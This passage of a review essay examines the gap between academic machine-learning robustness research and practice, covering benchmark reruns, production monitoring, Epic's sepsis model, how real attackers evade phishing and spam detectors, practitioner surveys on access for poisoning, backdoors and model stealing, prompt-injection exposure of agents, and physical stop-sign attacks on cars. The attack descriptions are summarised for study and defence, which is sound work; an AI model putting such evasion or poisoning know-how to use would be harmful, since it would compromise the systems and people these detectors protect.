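| TerraIncognita (wildlife photos) | Earlier benchmark | 46.1% | 47.6% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife photos) | 2026 rerun | 49.0% | 41.6% |

CORAL's score on the wildlife photos fell by six points, which put it well behind ordinary training. This is only one team's rerun, but a change that large makes a reported gain of one or two points hard to trust.

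Researchers still use DomainBed's procedure. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) tests a new training method under DomainBed's rules, on five of its datasets, with a network design from 2016, which makes the result easy to compare with earlier ones. DomainBed has also led to more sceptical work. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits it with making the field pay attention to rigorous evaluation, and asks whether methods for models that combine several kinds of data are improving.

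Another problem is that large pretrained models may have already seen the hidden test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warned that pretraining can leak information about the test domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the usual tests are now too easy for large models, possibly because the models saw the test images during pretraining.

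Businesses often keep their data in tables of dated records, and the usual academic tests can be misleading for these too. *TabReD* (2024) points out that papers often split such records at random, which lets a model train on records later than the ones it has to predict. It offers eight industrial datasets, from finance to food delivery, in which the test records come from a later period than the training records. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that methods that look up similar past cases are highly competitive on current benchmarks, but when the test respects time order, they do markedly worse and fall behind methods based on decision trees. A company that chose its method from a leaderboard with random splits could easily pick the wrong one.

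### Retraining, checks and rollback

Shreya Shankar and her colleagues interviewed 18 engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* and found that the engineers preferred simple remedies for distribution shift. They trained new models on fresh data instead of using advanced techniques.

Production teams usually began by comparing a new model with the current one on labelled examples that neither had trained on. At many companies, they then released the new model to perhaps 1% of users, checked it again and gradually extended it to the rest. If it performed badly, they could go back to an older or simpler version. They also added failures from live use to the test data, so the test kept changing. The individual datasets in DomainBed stay the same, which lets researchers compare results across years.

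Several engineers preferred to improve the data before changing the model, because this was faster. Some also noticed that gains from an experiment tended to shrink in the later stages of release, and one said that a full staged release could take several months. Under those conditions, an academic method that might add one point of accuracy probably isn't worth trying.

Retraining only helps if somebody notices it's needed. A model can keep returning valid-looking answers as their quality declines, so engineers monitor the data as well as the software. They check whether incoming records are complete, recent and in the expected format, and whether their statistics still match those of the training data. A format check could catch a fault like the duplicate rows behind Cloudflare's outage. It's harder to tell whether the model's answers are still right, because the true outcome may arrive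 much later or not at all.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on this work, 37 of them academic and 57 from less formal literature such as practitioners' guides. Software now does much of the detection, but people still do much of the setup, investigation and repair. None of the sources covered a whole production system. Of the 78 that presented an approach or a tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 included a test offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine included a test in live use. Production teams may be working on the more realistic problem, but there is little published evidence that their tools solve it.

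Some companies probably do much less than the engineers Shankar and her colleagues interviewed. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, cites earlier research that found most production models had no monitoring. It also cites 13 interviews in which practitioners complained about unreliable drift detection and the privacy risks of using another company's monitoring tools.

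The interview studies are small, and newer ones aren't necessarily larger. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) is based on interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe about turning prototypes into products. Shankar and her colleagues found their 18 participants through professional networks and online groups for people who run machine learning systems. People in such groups may be more careful than average.

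### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUC (the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without) of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues measured 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

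If staff got an alert for every score of 6 or more, the model would raise alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and still miss 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only about one in eight alerts would be correct. The model also identified 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic replied that the alert threshold was too low for most doctors and nurses and that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic also said the model would likely have helped those 183 patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

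Distribution shift explains only part of the failure. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, blamed the way Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. A later study, described in the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model did no better than chance when using only data from before patients had received any tests or treatment for sepsis.

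Shift also mattered. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The pandemic then changed the link between symptoms and sepsis, since fever in a patient with COVID-19 doesn't point to bacterial sepsis as it does in other patients. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023) reports that Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of false alerts. The AUC of 0.63 comes from earlier records, so COVID-19 can't explain the low score.

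Michigan's result wasn't unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies with a total of 922,754 cases and reported an AUC of 0.65.

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model with a different definition of sepsis. Epic said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that this definition hadn't existed when it developed the first model. The new version can also be trained on each hospital's own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same systems. All four systems had trained it on local records first, so the study can't separate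 the effect of local training from the effect of the new definition and design.

False alarms were still common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that nurses or care teams check the alerts and that each hospital test the model for itself. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

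### Why monitoring leads to fewer papers

Naveed and colleagues write that comparatively few studies examine monitoring in production. The usual explanations, which involve credit, data and how far the results apply elsewhere, are plausible, but none of these studies tested whether changing the rewards would change what people publish.

A paper on domain generalization can present a new algorithm, while a team that retrains its model every month does useful work that requires no new method. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* notes that researchers had studied the technical side of distribution shift but not how people find and fix it at work.

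Outsiders also rarely have the data. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) examined how sepsis models perform over time, but Epic's model wasn't public, so the researchers built imitations from its published list of inputs and trained them on MIMIC-IV, a research collection of hospital records. Wong, Currey and colleagues had access to the new version through their hospitals, but for Epic's own test results they cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees.

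A published finding from one organisation may not apply to another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have needed to set the new model's alert threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would have needed 37.

Live systems are also hard to study, regardless of incentives. An alert may lead a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, and Wong, Currey and colleagues used those orders to decide which patients had sepsis. The model could look more accurate simply because doctors had responded to its alerts. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions of the model without showing alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

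The sepsis studies complicate the explanation based on incentives. Wong, Otles and colleagues proposed no new method and tested another organisation's model on private records from a single health system, yet *JAMA Internal Medicine*, a leading medical journal, published their results. Medical researchers have a tradition of checking whether a prediction tool works outside the place where it was developed. This suggests that a field can reward such work, although hospitals also have unusually good records of what happened to each patient, and a missed case of sepsis can be fatal.

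### What fixed tests can isolate

Academic researchers can change one thing at a time in their tests, an advantage that production teams usually lack. Koh and colleagues accept that artificial shifts, such as new backgrounds behind the same objects, allow cleaner experiments than real shifts, but they warn that robustness to artificial shifts may not carry over to real ones.

*AI Gone Astray* shows what a controlled test can find. The AUC of the imitations with Epic's inputs fell by 0.08 to 0.20 over the years, and the researchers traced much of the loss to American hospitals' switch to a new system of diagnosis codes in 2015. When they retrained the models without the codes, the drop shrank by 0.15. Imitations of another company's model, which had more stable inputs, lost only 0.02 to 0.05. The study didn't account for the retraining that a hospital might do. Regular retraining might have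 restored the scores without anyone learning that the new codes had lowered them, and the next change of codes would have been another surprise.

Retraining also can't correct a mistake in the labels. If a hospital had retrained the first Epic model every month on the same billing codes, each new version would have had the same flaw.

It also requires recent local examples with known outcomes, and a hospital installing its first model may have none in usable form. That hospital does face something like the academic problem, because it has to rely on a model trained on other hospitals' patient data.

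## How attackers and practitioners behave around deployed systems

Unlike hospital scanners, spammers and fraudsters deliberately alter their messages to get past filters. Most of the experiments described so far assume that these attackers calculate the most damaging change they can make. But industry attendees at a July 2022 research seminar on machine learning security repeatedly observed that "Real attackers guess".

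*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023) has six authors, four from companies, including Meta and the security firm Norton, and two from universities. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident in which anyone had used adversarial examples or computed a gradient. They then examined three cases from industry.

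### Phishing pages that a detector couldn't place

A phishing page imitates a trusted website to steal passwords or money. A well-known security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from the deep learning phishing detector it was using at the time. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 pages, which human experts then had to sort.

The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers couldn't have predicted. This is largely the distribution shift that production teams handle by retraining. They also examined a small subset of the remaining pages and found that the people behind them had successfully used tricks that security staff have known about for decades.

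However, the sample may leave out the most sophisticated attacks. It contains pages that the detector was unsure about, but the detector would have confidently misclassified a properly optimised page as harmless, and no analyst would have looked at it.

Phishers also have to fool people, because a page that evades a detector can still earn them nothing if it looks odd enough to put visitors off. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier work on these attacks had only tried to fool the detector, and they set out to test whether the altered pages fool people as well.

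### Four layers at Facebook

Facebook's spam detector has four layers. The early layers are meant to block bulk attacks, including attempts to work out how the system decides by sending it many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach.

The final decision draws on several layers and is not immediate. A spammer whose post disappears may therefore not know why it was removed, or even that a machine learning model was involved. Apruzzese and colleagues call such systems "invisible" to attackers. Lowd and Meek's attack would be difficult here because it needs a clear verdict after each small change to a message.

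According to Apruzzese and colleagues, only a small portion of malicious activity gets through these defenses, and getting through takes attackers huge effort. One of the six authors, David Freeman, worked at Meta, which owns Facebook, so this is partly an insider's account and would have been hard to write otherwise.

### A contest that counted queries

The third case is a 2021 contest in which people tried to get phishing pages past a detector. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), the company supplied the detector, which examined a page's HTML code, and contestants had to change the code without changing how the page looked. Securelist, a security research site whose writers took part, reports that the contest used ten pages and seven detection models.

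The contest ranked teams by how few queries they sent to the detector. The winners needed 320 queries, or 32 per page, and were the last of the leading teams to submit a solution. The third-place team needed 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing and web pages.

Researchers usually judge a black-box attack by how many queries it needs. The winners had the better attack by that measure, but an attacker short of time might well prefer the other one. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that people's time and skill make up a large part of the resources an attack requires. They also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious signature is more expensive than optimising an adversarial example.

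The contest is weaker evidence about criminals than the phishing data, because the contestants knew they were facing machine learning models and had agreed to the organisers' rules. But it shows that skilled people can beat a detector of this kind without computing gradients.

### What 88 security papers measured

Apruzzese and colleagues then compared these cases with published research. Among all 1,549 papers that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, they found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, although both Facebook and the phishing company combined it with other methods. Only 3 of the 88 gave a cost in money, which covered expenses such as computing, and none counted people's time. Attack papers generally reported the number of queries, and defence papers reported how much the defence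 reduced performance.

The papers also used basic terms inconsistently. One defined a white-box attacker as someone who knows everything about the model, including its training data. Another used the term for an attacker who knows the model but not the training data, and a third called that setting "gray-box". A reader who compares two white-box results may be comparing attackers with different knowledge.

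Apruzzese and colleagues mostly blame difficulty and lack of access for the gap between these papers and real systems. Few companies open a working system to researchers, and building a realistic imitation is hard. They want companies to help by publishing outlines of their systems and paying outsiders who report flaws. They stress that the individual papers are sound and that the problem appears only in the field as a whole.

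Any team can record how long an attack took to build, so lack of access can't explain why no team reported its working hours. Perhaps authors leave the figure out because reviewers don't ask for it, or because an attack that took three people four months looks less impressive than one that took 320 queries. This is a guess, because the review counted what the papers contain and didn't ask their authors why.

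Success rates may have a similar problem. In a talk on *SpacePhish*, another study of phishing detectors, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) asked the audience whether they had ever read a paper about an attack that worked 3% of the time. At that rate, a phisher who puts up 10,000 pages would get 300 past the detector, which could provide a decent living. A researcher with the same result would probably keep working on the attack until its success rate was higher.

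### What outsiders can reach

Whether a published attack could work in practice depends partly on what access companies give outsiders. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could see or change in their systems (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024). The most common answer, from 32.8%, was that outsiders could send inputs and see the results but had no access to the model or its training data. Another 25.1% said outsiders had no access at all.

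A white-box evasion attack, the kind that Mądry and colleagues used to test their networks, was possible against 4.1% of the systems, and a black-box attack was possible against 34.6%. Even then, a black-box attack could need more queries than the system allowed. The table compares the query limits that practitioners reported with the number of queries that published attacks need.

| Queries | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers | Systems with this limit |
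|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

The remaining 19.1% of practitioners didn't answer. Most of the evasion papers use query counts in a range where almost no company sets its limit, and Grosse and colleagues want researchers to focus on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. But the mismatch is less serious than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works against any system that allows more, which by these figures is about 24% of them.

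Research on poisoning showed a similar mismatch. Grosse and colleagues used a survey of 16 poisoning papers. Thirteen of the papers assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data, and the other three assumed more. Among practitioners, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data. Many companies do train on data from public sources, though, where someone could tamper with it. Fewer than 10.7% of practitioners took between 10% and 30% of their data from such sources. Most of those who answered took less than that, often none, or much more.

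An attacker who needs to control 20% of a company's data is unlikely to manage it, even if the company takes half its data from the web. Attacks that need very little data seem more realistic, such as the one using expired web domains that Carlini and others described.

Grosse and colleagues examined six kinds of attack and found that each was possible against some of the systems, so they don't conclude that companies can ignore this research. Backdoor attacks were among the least often possible. In these, the attacker plants a hidden trigger in the training data and later uses it to control the model's answer. Only 4.7% of practitioners gave outsiders the access this requires, but 48.1% took a model from somebody else and trained it further, and that model could already contain a trigger. Membership inference was possible against 37.3% of systems and model stealing against 35.3%.

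"Possible" here means that outsiders had the necessary access. The survey figures don't show whether anyone used it or whether an attack would have succeeded. They also depend on what practitioners know about their own systems, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the true exposure may be higher. Chrome, for example, includes a phishing classifier that runs on the user's computer. For *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, researchers read the source code and reverse-engineered the software, and a determined phisher could presumably do the same.

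The survey also found no link between how much practitioners knew about AI security and how much access outsiders had. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model or the application may determine access instead. A translation service, for example, has to accept text from strangers no matter how well its engineers understand the risks.

### What practitioners say they worry about

Interviews suggest why companies rarely defend their models. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), interviewers from Microsoft spoke to the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security at 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28. Only five organisations had a working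 knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it.

One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malicious software, and described attacks on models as "futuristic". Ten of the 28 organisations were cybersecurity companies, so ordinary firms were probably even less prepared.

Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt the organisation most. Poisoning got ten votes and model stealing got six. Adversarial examples, the subject of most of the research described so far, got two, and their physical versions, such as altered traffic signs, got none. Few of these organisations had cars or drones to protect. Kumar and colleagues think poisoning may have come first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, so users could poison it without any knowledge of the model. *Comparative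 Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) recounts that users sent Tay abusive messages and that within 24 hours it was posting its own.

A 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues found some cases of evasion and poisoning attacks on real systems, and reports that 15 earlier interviews had turned up rudimentary attacks. But practitioners were more worried about ordinary security problems, such as weak access control and theft of computing resources. That fits the experience of a Microsoft team that attacked the company's own systems to find weaknesses. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) reports that access control and permissions were still the most important protection for machine learning systems.

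Practitioners may ignore attacks on models because they know little about them, or because they have judged the risk to be small. There is evidence for both. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on 15 interviews, found that people confused attacks on models with other security problems, and that more than a third felt unsure about the subject. For *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 people about why companies don't deploy defences. According to a summary by Kakkad and colleagues, one of the main obstacles was a lack of exposure to the subject and its tools. But practitioners in the 2022 survey who called an attack irrelevant often explained that the way they used the model made it infeasible.

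The same survey found that people who knew more about these attacks worried more about them. This suggests that ignorance is part of the explanation, but worried people may also take more courses, or a course on attacks may make attacks seem more common than they are. Kakkad and colleagues similarly found that people who had studied security were more concerned, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. However, they surveyed only 12 people and recruited some of them at a cybersecurity conference.

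Recent interview studies have turned to red teamers, who test language models by trying to make them misbehave. *Organization Matters* (2025) used the same questions for red teamers at companies and universities. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) explains that interviews are often the only way to study this work because companies usually treat it as confidential and academics tend to keep theirs private until they publish. The study based its questions on datasets and papers the interviewees had already released, to reduce the risk that they would describe an idealised version of their work.

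### When a defence pays for itself

A company can have good reasons not to install a defence that works. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that many threats don't justify the expense and lost accuracy of a robust model, because attacks are unlikely or because other measures would stop them more cheaply. It also identifies cases in which a company should be concerned.

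An invented example shows what the decision depends on. A filter handles 1,000,000 items a day. A defence would lower its accuracy by one percentage point, which means 10,000 more mistakes a day, and would stop half of the attacks that now succeed. Let N be the number of items, d the loss of accuracy, s the share of attacks stopped, and k the cost of a successful attack compared with an ordinary mistake. The defence breaks even when the number of attacks a day, A, satisfies

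$$s\,k\,A = d\,N \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A = \frac{0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000}{0.5\,k} = \frac{20{,}000}{k}$$

If an attack does no more harm than an ordinary mistake, such as one more unwanted advert in an inbox, k is 1 and the defence is worth having only above 20,000 attacks a day, or 2% of everything the filter handles. If each attack does 100 times as much harm, because it empties somebody's bank account, the defence is worth having above 200 attacks a day.

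Two of the assumptions are easy to challenge. Attackers may adapt to the defence, as the researchers who retested published defences did, so that it soon stops 5% of attacks instead of 50%. The company may also be able to limit the defence to some items, as Facebook's early layers handle most events before they reach the last layer. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Use of the defence | Extra mistakes a day | Break-even if k = 1 | Break-even if k = 100 |
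|---|---|---|---|
| On all items, stops half of the attacks | 10,000 | 20,000 attacks | 200 attacks |
| On all items, stops 5% of the attacks | 10,000 | 200,000 attacks | 2,000 attacks |
| On the riskiest 5% of items, stops half of the attacks among them | 500 | 1,000 attacks | 10 attacks |

A one-point loss of accuracy is also fairly modest. Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10. With that loss, the filter would make 76,000 more mistakes a day, and the break-even points in the first row would rise to 152,000 and 1,520 attacks.

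Where the defence is applied matters as much here as how strong it is, but a robustness leaderboard ranks defences only by strength. Research papers usually report d, and an adaptive test gives a rough estimate of s. The company has to supply A and k itself, and A is difficult to count because a successful attack looks like an ordinary item. If the company can only place A somewhere between 50 and 1,000 a day, and k is 100, it can't tell whether the defence in the first row is worth having.

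The people deciding whether to adopt a defence may also see only its drawbacks, because customers complain when a filter blocks legitimate messages but not when an attack goes unnoticed. A product team might then reject a defence that would have saved money. None of the interview studies tested this, and a team that rejected a defence for good reasons would look the same from outside.

*SpacePhish* applies the same reasoning to attackers, who will try to evade a detector only if doing so is profitable. A breakable defence can therefore be useful if breaking it costs more than the attacker would gain. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

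### Attacks that nobody reports

The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is stronger than the paper's evidence can support, as Apruzzese and colleagues admit. They put the title in quotation marks, and their poster for the paper ends with "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!" They describe such a proof as a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that nobody can reasonably be expected to supply. They also call for forensic research on adversarial examples, which might let an investigator tell from an altered input how somebody made it.

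Finding no gradient-based attacks in the AI Incident Database is fairly weak evidence that they do not happen, because the database includes an attack only if somebody notices it, recognises it and makes it public. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), which linked 320 of the database's incidents to 47 AI companies, explains that journalists, users and researchers submit the entries and that many concern harms such as discrimination or misinformation. A fraudster who used a gradient-based attack would also have a strong reason to keep it hidden.

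Companies have no agreed way to report such attacks either. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) say there are reports of several real AI security incidents, but no practical standards for collecting such reports. They propose a scheme for classifying incidents, developed in discussions with practitioners from companies, non-profits, research and government. Reporting was still under discussion in September 2026, when *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) addressed AI agents compromised by an attacker. Its contributors came from universities and from companies including Microsoft, IBM and Qualcomm.

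Later authors sometimes repeat the finding with fewer reservations. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that watch computer networks for intruders, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the point that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It argues that most defences against those attacks use a lot of resources and achieve little. The citation adds no new evidence about what intruders do, but the paper also gives good independent reasons to expect few such attacks: intruders can't see the model, the system isn't built to answer their queries, and the features it measures are so closely linked that changing one affects others.

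### If cheap tricks stop working

Attackers use old tricks because they still work. If companies learn to block these tricks, some attackers will give up and others will look for something better, as spammers did. Attackers' current methods therefore partly reflect how weak today's defences are, and research on stronger attacks may be useful preparation. Apruzzese and colleagues' own economic argument supports this, because an attacker who chooses the cheapest method that works will switch when that method fails.

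An attacker can use gradients against a company's model without having access to it. Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fool others, so an attacker can compute the gradients on their own model. Grosse and colleagues ask for more research on attacks in which the attacker knows neither the model nor its data, because many of the practitioners' systems would allow such attacks.

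Random guessing can also be effective. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who changes a malicious file at random, keeps whichever version does best against the detector, and repeats. This is close to a standard gradient attack, except that in a gradient attack the attacker uses the gradient to choose which changes to try. A patient attacker with a fast computer might make up much of the difference by trying more changes. If so, whether attackers compute gradients matters less than how much time and computation a successful attack takes by any method.

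Language models could reduce that cost. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the most expensive parts of an attack are human time and expertise, and an AI agent that can write and test code might replace some of both. If attacks became five times as common, the company in the invented example would face 250 expensive attacks a day instead of 50, and a defence that wasn't worth having would become worthwhile. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025, people still clearly outperformed an automated search, but that search wasn't a general-purpose agent, and agents have improved since.

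Defenders are using language models too. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres, where staff monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. When the study began, it was unclear whether or how such centres used language models. All 25 already had experience with the models, so the study can't show how common their use is. If the models help staff sort through suspicious items, a company might be able to check far more than the 9,000 pages that one detector set aside in a month, which would give it a better count of the attacks it faces.

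Agents also make it harder to say who has access to a system. An agent that reads emails or web pages is exposed to prompt injection even if its owner lets nobody query it, because it takes in text from strangers. The 25.1% of practitioners who gave outsiders no access could lose that protection by connecting an agent to an inbox. Grosse and colleagues' survey can't show how many have done so, because it dates from 2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

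## Testing a model alone and testing the whole product: traffic signs

A model is only one part of a product, as with Facebook's layered spam filter, so an attack that fools the model may not affect the product. Researchers have measured this unusually well in cars that read traffic signs.

*On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey of attacks on self-driving software and defences against them, distinguishes two levels of testing. A component-level test measures how the attacked model performs alone, for example how often it misses a sign. A system-level test measures how the vehicle drives after the rest of its software, including object tracking and braking control, has acted on the model's output. Only 16 of the 63 works in the survey (25.4%) included a system-level test. For object detection by camera, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%.

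### A stop sign and a phone camera

The best-known experiment on altered signs is by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph. A neural network classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of the sampled video frames and in every photograph taken from fixed positions.

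The team had trained the network themselves on a public collection of sign photographs rather than taking it from a car, and they cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When the cropping was partly random, the success rate averaged 70%.

Eykholt and colleagues had good reasons for choosing road signs. Signs matter for safety, and they are so plain that changes are hard to hide. An attacker may also be able to reach a sign but not a car's software. The experiment was also convenient. It needed a phone, public data and an ordinary car, and anyone can understand a photograph of a stop sign that a computer mistakes for a speed limit sign. That convenience probably helped the idea spread, though nobody has tested this.

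A classifier like the one Eykholt's team used only has to name the object in a cropped picture. A car needs a detector, which first has to find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon appeared in reply. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), it showed that the attack did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt's team had shared its data with the critics and commented on their draft, and it then extended its attack to a detector.

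### A simulated car that always stopped

A detector is only one component of a self-driving car. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed altered stop signs on a real road and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then fed those rates into a driving simulator. The strongest attack hid the sign from its detector 71.2% of the time, yet the simulated car stopped at the line in every run, at speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

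The attacks mostly worked at distances where they made no difference to the car's braking. One attack succeeded 53.1% of the time overall, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector still recognised the sign in 90.4% of frames. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake, so the tracking software had registered the sign in time.

However, when Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the whole system, the car ran the stop line around 70 percentage points more often. The rest of the software had protected the car only from attackers who didn't account for that software. Blurring had similarly protected image classifiers until Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as part of the network they were attacking.

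### Four cars on a rooftop

Some of the same researchers then tested real products. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and drove them past altered signs on the empty roof of a parking structure. The paper lists five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but doesn't specify which four the team tested.

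The team tried three published attacks designed to hide a sign, each in two versions, on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to react to it. This tests the whole sign-recognition system, but not whether the car would have braked. The team excluded signs that a car could not read without an attack, which left 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version, and ran each three times.

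The attack succeeded every time in two of the 30 combinations, both against the same car's stop sign display, and failed every time in the rest. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for black-box attacks in the original papers. The published rates didn't predict which attack would do best. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its authors had reported fooling a commercial car. One of the two attacks that worked had a published rate of 18.9%.

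Poor replication of the attacks is an unlikely explanation. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original authors. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better.

Three runs are few, though. An attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that sometimes work. The paper argues that identical results make further statistical testing unnecessary. That claim is too strong for any single combination, but 84 failures in 90 runs leave little doubt about the overall pattern.

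The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes the sales of all five listed brands and assumes that every model from a brand behaves like the one tested.

The study also suggests that researchers had concentrated on a sign that many products don't read. Five of the six earlier papers it lists on such physical attacks used only stop signs in their physical tests, but only two of the four cars could display a stop sign.

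### Signs that stay in memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues think one major reason for the low success rate is that many cars store the signs they detect. To test this, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

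An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must succeed at every moment when the car could register it. An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign has to succeed only once. Suppose the car detects signs from a distance d, travels at speed v, and needs a time t to register one. It then has m chances, and the two system-level success rates are

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j,\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-g_j),\qquad m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

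Here SysHA is the rate for hiding a sign and SysAA the rate for making a false one appear. The attack's success rate at chance j is f_j for hiding and g_j for a false sign. (Researchers usually measure these rates in n bands of distance, so the paper raises each band's rate to the power m/n.)

In an invented example, a car has four chances to register a stop sign. The attack hides the sign in 90% of frames at three of them and in 10% at the other, so a paper that averaged the frames would report 70%. The system-level rate is

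$$0.9\times0.9\times0.9\times0.1\approx 7\%$$

If an attack with the same four rates were trying to make a false sign appear, it would succeed 99.9% of the time.

The table applies this to the three published attacks. The per-frame and system-level columns come from white-box tests.

| Attack, by year of publication | Worst distance band | Average per frame | System-level estimate | Combinations that worked on cars |
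|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10.0% | 56.8% | 6.6% | 1 of 10 |
| 2019 | 56.6% | 87.1% | 45.1% | 1 of 10 |
| 2022 | 3.1% | 47.5% | 5.2% | 0 of 10 |

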